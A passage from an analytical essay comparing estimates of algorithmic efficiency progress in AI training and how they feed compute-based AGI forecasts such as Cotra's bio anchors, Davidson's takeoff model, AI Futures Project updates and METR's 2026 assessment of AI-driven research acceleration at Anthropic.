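This estimate includes post-training, the further training a model gets after it learns to predict text, and it concerns an ability with obvious economic value. But it relies on only two model families to convert compute into task length, and its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37 times a year.

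### The price of running a model

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the price of getting a given benchmark score from a trained model. Between April 2024 and late 2025, this price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the models with the best performance for their price. Competition and cheaper chips account for part of the fall. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, whose prices should stay close to the cost of running them. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remaining factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms.

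The number matches the 2024 estimate for training, but it is for the compute used to run models. Training compute and running compute can move in opposite directions, because developers often train a small model for much longer than is efficient so that it needs less compute to run. The price decline also varied with performance. On a test of difficult science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year at the highest level of performance and 1.7-fold at the lowest.

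### Catching up with an existing capability

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, in Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, Scher picked out the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to measure how fast the required compute fell. One way of averaging the slopes gives a 60-fold reduction per year, and the median slope gives 16-fold. Scher's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

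Each line is based on only a few models, so the method can give absurd results. At one level of capability, the estimated efficiency gain was 30,000-fold a year. Ho's review gives another example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

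Even a perfect measurement of catching up would overstate the rate of progress that a forecaster like Cotra needs. Once a strong model exists, other developers can train a smaller model on its output, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger language model's performance with only 3% as much training compute. Distillation lets developers reproduce an existing capability with much less compute, but it doesn't help them surpass the best existing model, because there is no stronger model to learn from.

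Someone has to build transformative AI, in Cotra's sense, before anyone can copy it, so the relevant measure is frontier progress. This is the rate at which better algorithms reduce the compute needed for capabilities that no model has yet reached. It is harder to measure than progress in reproducing existing capabilities, because nobody trains very large models with outdated methods for comparison.

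### Too much progress for so few inventions

Ho's best guess is that training as a whole, including post-training, becomes 10 times as efficient each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He admitted that the number looks odd. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its methods should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models have fairly similar designs.

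A simpler comparison gives a lower estimate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on a broad test of knowledge. Ho used the way scores rise with compute among GPT models to estimate that algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

He offered two explanations for the high estimates. Developers may have improved their data more than their algorithms, and some algorithms may become more valuable as training runs grow.

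### Testing the inventions themselves

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by testing individual inventions. They measured compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs C FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new method needs C / f(C), the gain is f(C). Earlier studies generally treated f as a constant, but Gundlach and colleagues let it vary with C.

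They started with ablation experiments, which test how much each part of a system matters by removing or replacing one part at a time. In a small modern language model, they switched individual parts back to older versions, such as the method for tracking word order or the rule for adjusting parameters. Most of the newer versions reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

The savings also overlapped. The comparison started from an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common design for processing language before 2017, and ended with a modern Transformer, the design almost all language models have used since. The separate savings multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the changes combined gave a factor of only 7.9.

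Gundlach and colleagues took estimates for other improvements from earlier research: a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, about 3 for better datasets, and about 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplied by the measured 7.9, these give about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with scale

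The experiments so far used very small training runs. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and measured how fast their prediction error fell. After subtracting the error that no model can avoid, they found:

LSTM error ∝ C^(−0.067)

Transformer error ∝ C^(−0.093)

The Transformer's error falls faster than the LSTM's as compute increases, so its advantage widens as training runs grow. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a Transformer at a fairly high error, and 29 times as much at a lower error. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4, even if nobody invents anything new.

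Other improvements reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at any scale. A Transformer with several parts returned to early versions had a scaling exponent of 0.089, nearly the same as the 0.093 of a modern Transformer.

A second gain that grows with scale comes from how developers divide compute between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues advised in 2020 that most extra compute should go into larger models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, and demonstrated this with the model Chinchilla. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, this correction cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, and by a factor of almost 400 at 10²⁷ FLOP. All of that increase would come from larger training runs, without any further discovery.

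Extrapolated to 2023, the gains since 2012 are:

| Improvement | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early Transformer | 352 |
| Dividing compute better between parameters and data | 3.7 |
| Gains that don't depend on scale | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows account for 88% of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the total is about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would give over ten years.

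The total corresponds to a gain of 2.1 times a year, compared with about 2.8 in the 2024 study. The real difference is smaller, because a 22,000-fold gain over the same 11 years is 2.5 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the remaining factor of 6.5 may come from data, smaller inventions or errors in their exponents.

The errors could be large because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure requires an extrapolation of about five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs than Transformers, and better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

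The main conclusion is more secure than the estimated total, because the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in all of these tests. The conclusion may even be understated. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts models also grows with scale. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2-fold gain.

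### Progress compared with what?

When efficiency gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. Suppose a developer trains a larger mixture-of-experts Transformer every year without improving the method. The models' efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers, so that comparison shows no progress.

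The compute requirements in Cotra's forecast assume 2020 algorithms, which already included the Transformer, so the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM can't lower them again. But a long-run trend that begins in 2012 includes that advantage, which keeps growing with compute after 2020.

The Chinchilla correction came after her report, but she may have allowed for some of it. In her formula, data grows as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters, which is closer to Chinchilla's power of roughly 1 than to the power of about 0.37 that Kaplan and colleagues' advice implies.

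### Better data

Ho credits much of the measured progress to data. He draws on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, which argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that compute doesn't explain. Developers used to train on largely unsorted web pages, but they now filter text heavily, generate some of it with other models, and spend billions of dollars on data. Better data could also explain why models improved in the year before Ho's review even though training compute grew little.

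Patel and Han ran the most direct test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They collected a published training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. The recipes range from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's, and the datasets from web pages linked on Reddit to a heavily filtered collection drawn from much of the web. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

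At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The product of these gains is about 44, but moving from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 versions improved efficiency only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. As in the ablation experiments, multiplying separately measured gains overstates the combined gain.

Frontier progress may be faster than this low rate. Patel and Han left out post-training, human expert data and text written by other models, and their runs were too small to show gains that appear only at scale. They also point out that many changes to model design were valuable because they kept very large training runs stable, a benefit that experiments with small models can't measure.

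Data might also account for a smaller share of progress at the frontier. Mediocre text takes up a small model's limited capacity, but a large model can learn from a lot of it without much harm. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. So the experiment is good evidence that data matters a great deal, but not that it accounts for three quarters of progress in the largest models.

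### Byrnes's decomposition

Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), sorts the improvements into five groups:

- Changes to the core learning algorithm. Apart from the Transformer itself, he guesses that these have gained less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year.
- Methods that let a model work with long texts. He considers these important but has no number for them.
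- Engineering that makes better use of particular chips. This can save a lot of money, but it has a limit, since a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time.
- Better data, including distillation.
- Changes that efficiency doesn't describe well, such as training from human feedback or training models to reason at length before answering.

He checked the account against nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later, a 600-fold drop. Byrnes suggests one way to divide it:

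6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (core algorithms) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (data) = 600

The cost halved every nine months, which is similar to the 2024 estimate, but part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and better use of chips, which don't reduce the number of FLOP. Byrnes attributes a factor of 40 to better core algorithms and data, which do reduce it, and that is a halving every 16 months. His breakdown is a guess, and he says he has no experience training language models.

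Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is also a halving every nine months. Training time also falls when engineers keep chips busier, so it may not be a pure measure of FLOP either.

Byrnes suspects a similar problem in an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that algorithms improve about fourfold a year. Suppose a company buys more chips, and connecting them lowers the share of their capacity in use from 60% to 40%, but its engineers then get it back to 60%. If the company calls this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, and a forecaster multiplies it by the growth in compute, the forecaster counts the same improvement twice. But Amodei knows far more than Byrnes about how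 Anthropic trains its models, and some of his figure may come from better data.

### Multiplying two trends

Most compute-based forecasts add the growth of physical compute to the growth of algorithmic efficiency, both in OOM a year, as though neither affected the other. If part of the algorithmic gain depends on scale, the sum becomes:

growth of effective compute = c + (a + s × c)

Here c is the growth of physical compute, a is the algorithmic progress that would happen even if compute stayed fixed, and s is the extra efficiency, in OOM, that comes with each additional OOM of compute.

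The distinction doesn't matter as long as compute keeps growing at its old rate. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses a single rate for algorithmic progress and argues that gains of this kind wouldn't change its results, because they have the same effect as faster compute growth. But if compute growth slows, algorithmic progress slows too, and a forecaster who treats the two trends as independent will miss the slowdown in algorithmic progress.

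Forethought gives a rough idea of the size of s. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, it calculates that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 7 months while compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. By that measure, about half of the progress depended on larger training runs.

The next table applies this to the gap of 11 orders of magnitude between GPT-3's training compute and Cotra's medium-horizon requirement. Physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year at first, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year.

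| Growth of physical compute | Years if the trends are independent | Years if half of algorithmic progress depends on compute | Years if all of it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues at 0.56 OOM a year | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Half as fast from the start | 15 | 17 | 21 |
| Stops at the start | 23 | 46 | never |

The last column resembles the model of Whitfill and colleagues, but their reasoning is different. They assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and that compute for those experiments is the main constraint. Algorithmic progress then settles at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute, so halving compute growth halves the growth of time horizons. When they also account for the number of human researchers, time horizon growth falls by about 45% instead. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, they calculated that a model that can do month-long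 tasks half of the time would arrive in 2033 rather than 2029.

Their assumption rules out the possibility that AI systems doing research could speed up algorithmic progress without more compute. Forethought adds that scale dependence doesn't settle that question. Scale dependence means that past progress would have been slower with fixed compute, but larger training runs may also reveal methods that nobody could have discovered at a smaller scale, so past trends could mislead in either direction.

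If developers can keep improving their data without larger training runs, a slowdown in compute would hurt progress less than the table suggests. Nobody has measured how the gains from better data change with scale at the frontier.

### The estimates side by side

A yearly gain of f corresponds to a halving time of 12 × log 2 / log f months.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Halving time (months) |
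|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, as Christiano read her survey | Six fields of computing | 1.3× to 1.9× | 13 to 36 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Training of image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7× | 16 |
| Epoch AI's 2024 study | Training to predict text, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8× | 8 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training, by combined benchmark score | 6× | 5 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Training, by length of task | 3.5× | 7 |
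| *The Price of Progress* | Running a finished model | 3× | 8 |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing capability | 16× to 60× | 2 to 3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known inventions, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1× | 11 |
| Byrnes | Core algorithms only, since 2018 | up to 1.3× | about 30 or more |
| Ho's review for Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10× | 4 |
| Patel and Han | Recipes and data in small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.6× | 18 |

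The low estimates for language models come from experiments or from counting known inventions, and they leave out much of what developers do. The high estimates come from comparing finished models and include everything that makes a benchmark score easier to reach, such as copying stronger models or training for the test. Threefold a year falls between the two groups and is a reasonable central assumption for frontier progress while compute keeps growing, but the evidence doesn't rule out half or twice that rate in orders of magnitude (about 1.7-fold or ninefold a year).

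By late 2026, estimates of the rate of efficiency progress still differed by an order of magnitude (Tadepalli 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). Tadepalli modeled whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress with a fixed amount of compute. They did so in 49% of the simulations, and knowing the rate of efficiency progress would have removed 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

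### How fast progress reaches the 2020 ceilings

Cotra capped algorithmic progress at 2 to 5 OOM for the rest of the century, depending on the anchor. At threefold a year, or 0.48 OOM, progress would reach a 2 OOM cap in 2 / 0.48 = 4.2 years and a 3 OOM cap in 6.3 years.

| Gain per year | 2 OOM (lifetime, short horizon) | 3 OOM (genome, medium horizon) | 4 OOM (long horizon) | 5 OOM (evolution) |
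|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years | 26 years |
| 2.1× | 6 years | 9 years | 12 years | 16 years |
| 3× | 4 years | 6 years | 8 years | 10 years |
| 10× | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |

Counting from 2020, threefold annual progress would have reached the lowest ceiling in 2024 and the medium-horizon ceiling in 2026. Even the slower rate that Patel and Han measured in small models would reach the lowest ceiling by about 2030. The 44-fold gain in image classification in Cotra's main source was already 1.6 OOM in seven years, yet she allowed only 2 OOM in 80 years for two of her anchors.

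The ceilings could still be right, because the studies measure progress towards things AI can already do, not towards a transformative model, and often use a baseline older than 2020. But the measurements show no sign of progress flattening out after 2 or 3 OOM, so a forecaster who keeps the ceilings needs another reason for them.

Scale-dependent gains also make a fixed ceiling hard to define. Suppose a new method cuts the compute for a training run tenfold if the run would otherwise take 10²⁷ FLOP, and 1,000-fold if it would take 10³⁴. Discovering the method immediately lowers a requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP to 10³¹. A forecaster who had tested it only at 10²⁷ FLOP would lower the requirement only to 10³³, and would give a date about two years too late even if effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year.

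## Forecasts after 2023: faster algorithms and less reliance on the brain

Cotra's model based the compute requirement on the brain and had algorithms improve at a fixed rate. Tom Davidson's 2023 model also based the requirement on the brain, but made algorithmic progress depend on how much research people and AI systems do. Later forecasters put faster growth rates into his model, and some then stopped basing the requirement on the brain.

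### Davidson's feedback loop

In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson assumes that training AGI would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which lies between Cotra's medium- and long-horizon medians. He measures progress toward AGI by the share of cognitive tasks that AI can "readily" perform, weighting each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. AI can readily perform a task if organizations could profitably set it up to do so within a year. Davidson assumes that training AI to readily perform all of these tasks takes 10,000 times as much compute as training it to perform a fifth of them, so the first fifth would take 10³² FLOP.

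The brain estimate also affects forecasts of how many AI systems can run at once. In 2023 an Nvidia A100 chip performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost about $1 an hour to rent, so 10¹⁵ FLOP/s cost about $10 an hour. Davidson therefore expects AI to be cheaper than people at most tasks as soon as it can do them.

The feedback loop has four steps:

1. Spending, chips and algorithms determine the effective compute of the largest training run.
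2. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can perform, including tasks in AI research and chip design.
3. AI takes over those tasks and human researchers move to the remaining ones, so more research gets done.
4. Algorithms and chips improve faster, which raises effective compute and brings more tasks within reach.

For the fourth step, Davidson borrows a model from growth economics in which each doubling of research input produces 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. In his original settings, research input grows by a little under 20% a year before AI contributes much. Algorithms therefore become about 1.24 times as efficient each year (1.19^1.25).

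AI speeds up research only a little at first, because the tasks it can't do limit overall progress. In a simpler model than Davidson's, suppose research needs every task in fixed proportions and AI does its share at no cost. If AI does 20% of the work, the same researchers can concentrate on the other 80% and get 1.25 times as much done. If AI does 50%, they get twice as much done, and if it does 90%, ten times as much.

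Most of the acceleration therefore comes close to full automation. In a later run of Davidson's model with updated inputs, progress takes off only once AI can do more than 80% of AI research and development. Effective compute then grows by about 10 orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation, and 6 or 7 of those come from better algorithms.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the median's shift from 2053 to 2043 to this loop. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) instead gives 2040 as the model's original date for AGI. The dates probably differ because 2040 comes from a single run with Davidson's preferred settings, while 2043 is a median over many runs.

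Epoch AI's GATE model sets its compute requirement the same way Cotra and Davidson do, and also lets AI automate research tasks. With its median settings, it puts AGI in 2034.

### The 2025 update

In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model by replacing its growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements and estimating the compute requirement from existing AI systems instead of from the brain.

| Settings | Date of full economic automation |
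|---|---|
| Davidson's original settings | 2040 |
| Measured growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| New requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Measured growth was four- to fivefold a year for physical training compute and threefold a year for algorithmic efficiency. To reproduce the threefold figure, Crox kept Davidson's 1.25 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research input and raised the growth of research input to 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4^1.25 ≈ 3.

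To estimate the compute requirement, he guessed that the best AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He estimated their effective compute at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, measured relative to 2022 algorithms. Davidson had guessed that going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes 6 orders of magnitude more effective compute. Starting at 2.5% leaves a little over 5 orders of magnitude, which gives a new requirement of about 2 × 10³² FLOP.

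The 2.5% figure is a judgment, but the answer doesn't depend heavily on it. On Davidson's scale, the difference between 1% and 10% of tasks is about 1.5 OOM, or less than a year and a half at the measured growth rate. The 6 OOM gap affects the answer more. It is also partly based on biology, because one of the seven considerations behind it was how animal behavior changes with brain size.

Crox also ran more extreme cases. A conservative one gave 2035. An aggressive one assumed that 2024 systems could already automate 10% of research tasks and that the gap was 4.5 orders of magnitude. In that case, AI would automate all tasks by the end of 2026, which has not happened. The usually quoted date of about 2030 is an average across his cases.

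### Why the published growth rates differ

According to Crox, effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's original model, but the measured rate is 12-fold. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives a modelled rate of 3.6-fold and a measured rate of 10.7-fold.

The gap between the new figures comes from physical compute. Both sources put algorithmic improvement at threefold a year. Crox multiplies this by 4, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for the growth of training runs. The retrospective multiplies it by about 3.6, derived from separate estimates for spending, prices and the length of training runs. Crox noticed a similar mismatch in Epoch AI's figures, where the separate estimates for spending and hardware efficiency multiply to only about 3.5, while the direct estimate for training compute was 4.6.

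The gap between the old figures is harder to explain. Davidson's settings support the lower one:

1.19 (share of world output spent on chips) × 1.55 (share of chips in the largest run) × 1.03 (economic growth) × 1.24 (algorithms) ≈ 2.4

Slow improvement in chips brings this to about 2.5. Cotra's full rates after 2025 give 2.6. To reach 3.6 with algorithms improving 1.3-fold a year, physical compute would have to grow 2.8-fold a year, faster than either of them assumed for that period. The retrospective also uses 3.6 for the measured growth of physical compute, so it may have repeated that number by mistake.

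The choice between the new figures changes the time needed to close a 12 OOM gap by only about half a year, while the choice between the old ones changes it by more than eight years. The choice of old figure also affects how much of what the old forecasts missed is due to algorithms. Algorithms account for about three quarters of it if the old figure is 3.6-fold growth, but only a little over half if it is 2.5-fold growth, with faster growth in physical compute accounting for the rest.

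### Replacing the brain with task length

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, stopped using comparisons with the brain altogether in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that trends in benchmark scores are now better evidence about the compute requirement. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would keep over all its human programmers if it had to choose.

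The group starts from METR's time horizons for coding tasks. It guesses what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, then extrapolates the trend to find how much effective compute a model would need to reach that horizon.

A rough calculation shows how this sets a requirement. Suppose that time horizons double every seven months while effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year. Each doubling then takes 0.6 OOM. Starting from a horizon of one eight-hour day:

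| Horizon needed | Doublings | Extra effective compute (OOM) | Years at constant growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 4.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| One working year | 8.0 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Ten working years | 11.3 | 6.8 | 6.6 |

The table's range is about 4 OOM, compared with 13 OOM between Cotra's lifetime and evolution medians. But the shape of the trend is also uncertain. The group thinks each doubling should eventually take less effort than the one before, because a system that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If each doubling took 10% less compute than the last, even an infinite horizon would need only 6 OOM.

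The model then has two more stages. An Automated Coder speeds up experiments, but someone still has to choose which experiments to run and interpret the results, a skill the group calls research taste. When AI matches the best human researcher at this skill too, it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher and human researchers become unnecessary. The last stage covers how fast such systems improve themselves. In some simulations they reach superintelligence within months, and in others progress slows until developers add more computing power.

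In most simulations, software contributes more to progress towards AGI than training compute does. This makes algorithmic progress, which Cotra studied less than any other input, the most important one.

By August 2026 the group was less satisfied with time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did. They added two ways to set the requirement, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. They preferred uplift. Since an uplift of 1 means no help, they subtracted 1, estimated how quickly the remainder doubles, and extended that trend.

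Records of real work also cast doubt on the time horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that AI completes much shorter tasks inside companies than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Several months earlier, METR's benchmark had put the 50% horizon near a full day.

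OpenAI's figures, however, don't show slow growth. In March its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long, so their horizon at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds much slower growth for tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. AI may be completing longer tasks some of the time without becoming reliable at them, which would matter a great deal for whether it can replace programmers.

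### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

All of these forecasting models required an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up AI research, and until late 2026 the public evidence was mostly surveys and guesses. METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. It concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered a speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

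The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of it to AI, mostly to AI assisting researchers rather than working alone.

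Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

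The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the overall improvement. Growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls, those with access to the strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual workers doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

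### What a speed-up does to a fixed rate

If METR is right, the rate of algorithmic progress must have risen by a larger factor than the overall pace. Suppose benchmark scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, as in Ho and colleagues' formula. Suppose also that Anthropic started from the industry-wide annual rates of 3.6-fold growth in physical compute and threefold algorithmic progress, which total 1.03 orders of magnitude a year. Since growth in physical compute didn't speed up, better algorithms and data must account for all of the increase in the overall pace.

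| Speed-up in benchmark progress | Total growth (OOM per year) | Algorithmic progress (OOM per year) | Algorithmic gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.03 | 0.48 | 3× |
| 1.3× | 1.34 | 0.79 | 6× |
| 1.9× | 1.96 | 1.41 | 25× |
| 3× | 3.10 | 2.54 | 350× |

These rates are illustrative, because Anthropic's starting point isn't public and a benchmark score is an imperfect measure of effective compute. But they show how far off a forecast could be if it assumes a fixed threefold rate. At 1.96 OOM a year, the last 5 OOM before some milestone would take two and a half years instead of almost five. If AI is causing the acceleration, better AI should raise the rate further.

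The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offered a different explanation. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in 2024. At about that time, OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index roughly doubled in speed, while Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, because the agents weren't yet good enough. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training about a year later.

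This fits the lower estimate for all developers together, since part of the industry had already sped up by the time METR's comparison begins. It would also mean that progress sped up once and may stay at the new rate, which a forecaster could then treat as fixed. The two explanations lead to different forecasts for 2027. If AI's help is the main cause, Anthropic's pace should keep rising without another change in training methods.

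### The November 2026 forecasts

The AI Futures Project largely accepted METR's figures. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it had been historically. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

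| Date of forecast | What changed |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | New model gives full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than the group's previous one |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates; uplift and revenue added |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

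(The April figures are from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).)

Kokotajlo had previously estimated a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The group now also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

Simple extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. For example, extending the recent trend in AI systems' research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The group also took its full model's simulations and kept only those that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those simulations was February 2027, but it moved later when the simulations also had to match a much smaller speed-up in May.

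That filtering deserves less weight than the simple trends. It relies on the small fraction of simulations that matched a surprising observation, and Lifland and colleagues suspect that some of the model's settings or structure are wrong, though they call their search for the error highly preliminary. Several of the trends also share a weakness, because they depend on METR's interpretation of the same year at one company.

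OpenAI's data show that automation was still uneven. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. In Davidson's framework, poorly automated tasks like these limit how much automating the rest can speed up research. Researchers still found the agents valuable, and said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep them for three months.

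Cotra now works at METR. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her view that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

### Algorithms or anchors

In February 2026, before any of METR's findings, Scott Alexander tried to explain in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* why Cotra's forecast was too late. He concluded that she and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices but had badly underestimated algorithmic progress. He blamed the choice of evidence, arguing that matching AlexNet was an easy target with little room for improvement, while researchers at the frontier were working on much harder problems. In his view, correcting this input alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations.

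The constant-growth approximation of Cotra's medium-horizon forecast can test that claim:

| Correction | Date |
|---|---|
| None | 2044 |
| Algorithms improve 3× a year, with Cotra's 3 OOM ceiling | 2043 |
| The same from 2025, without the ceiling | 2036 |
| The same from 2020, without the ceiling | 2032 |
| Physical compute also grows 3.6× a year | 2030 |

Alexander is right only if the correction also removes the ceiling. With the ceiling in place, the forecast still depends on cheaper chips and larger budgets. The ceiling, which he doesn't discuss, therefore mattered as much as the rate.

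He also attributes Crox's date of 2030 to putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, but those numbers alone gave late 2034. Crox got the earlier date by also cutting the requirement by almost four orders of magnitude, which by itself made more difference than the new growth rates did.

Some readers of the retrospective therefore replied that the anchors had been wrong too. One objected that a sound method would never have produced an anchor in which tiny worms do most of the computing, and that the high and low anchors cancelling out does not justify the method. If an economist's forecast ranged from the end of the world to a gift of alien technology, nobody would trust the middle just because the extremes balanced.

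The same critic compared Cotra's method with an ordinary Fermi estimate. If someone multiplies five numbers that are each typically wrong by a factor of 2, the errors partly offset each other, and the result is typically wrong by a factor of about 5. A Fermi estimate fails if even one number is wrong by many orders of magnitude, and the critic thought forecasters understood the compute requirement too poorly to rule that out.

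Alexander partly agrees. He thinks AI's record on short tasks has ruled out the shortest horizon, and that a horizon of years is unlikely to be necessary. He thinks the true horizon may be weeks or months, which would put all three horizon anchors off by at least an order of magnitude, but he still considers such errors small.

With Cotra's original growth rates, lowering the medium-horizon compute requirement by about 6 orders of magnitude would also have given 2030, so the date alone can't show whether the error was in the requirement or in her estimate of algorithmic progress. The algorithmic error is better established, though not necessarily larger, because researchers have measured algorithmic progress, whereas nobody will know the true requirement until someone builds the system.

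### Test-time compute

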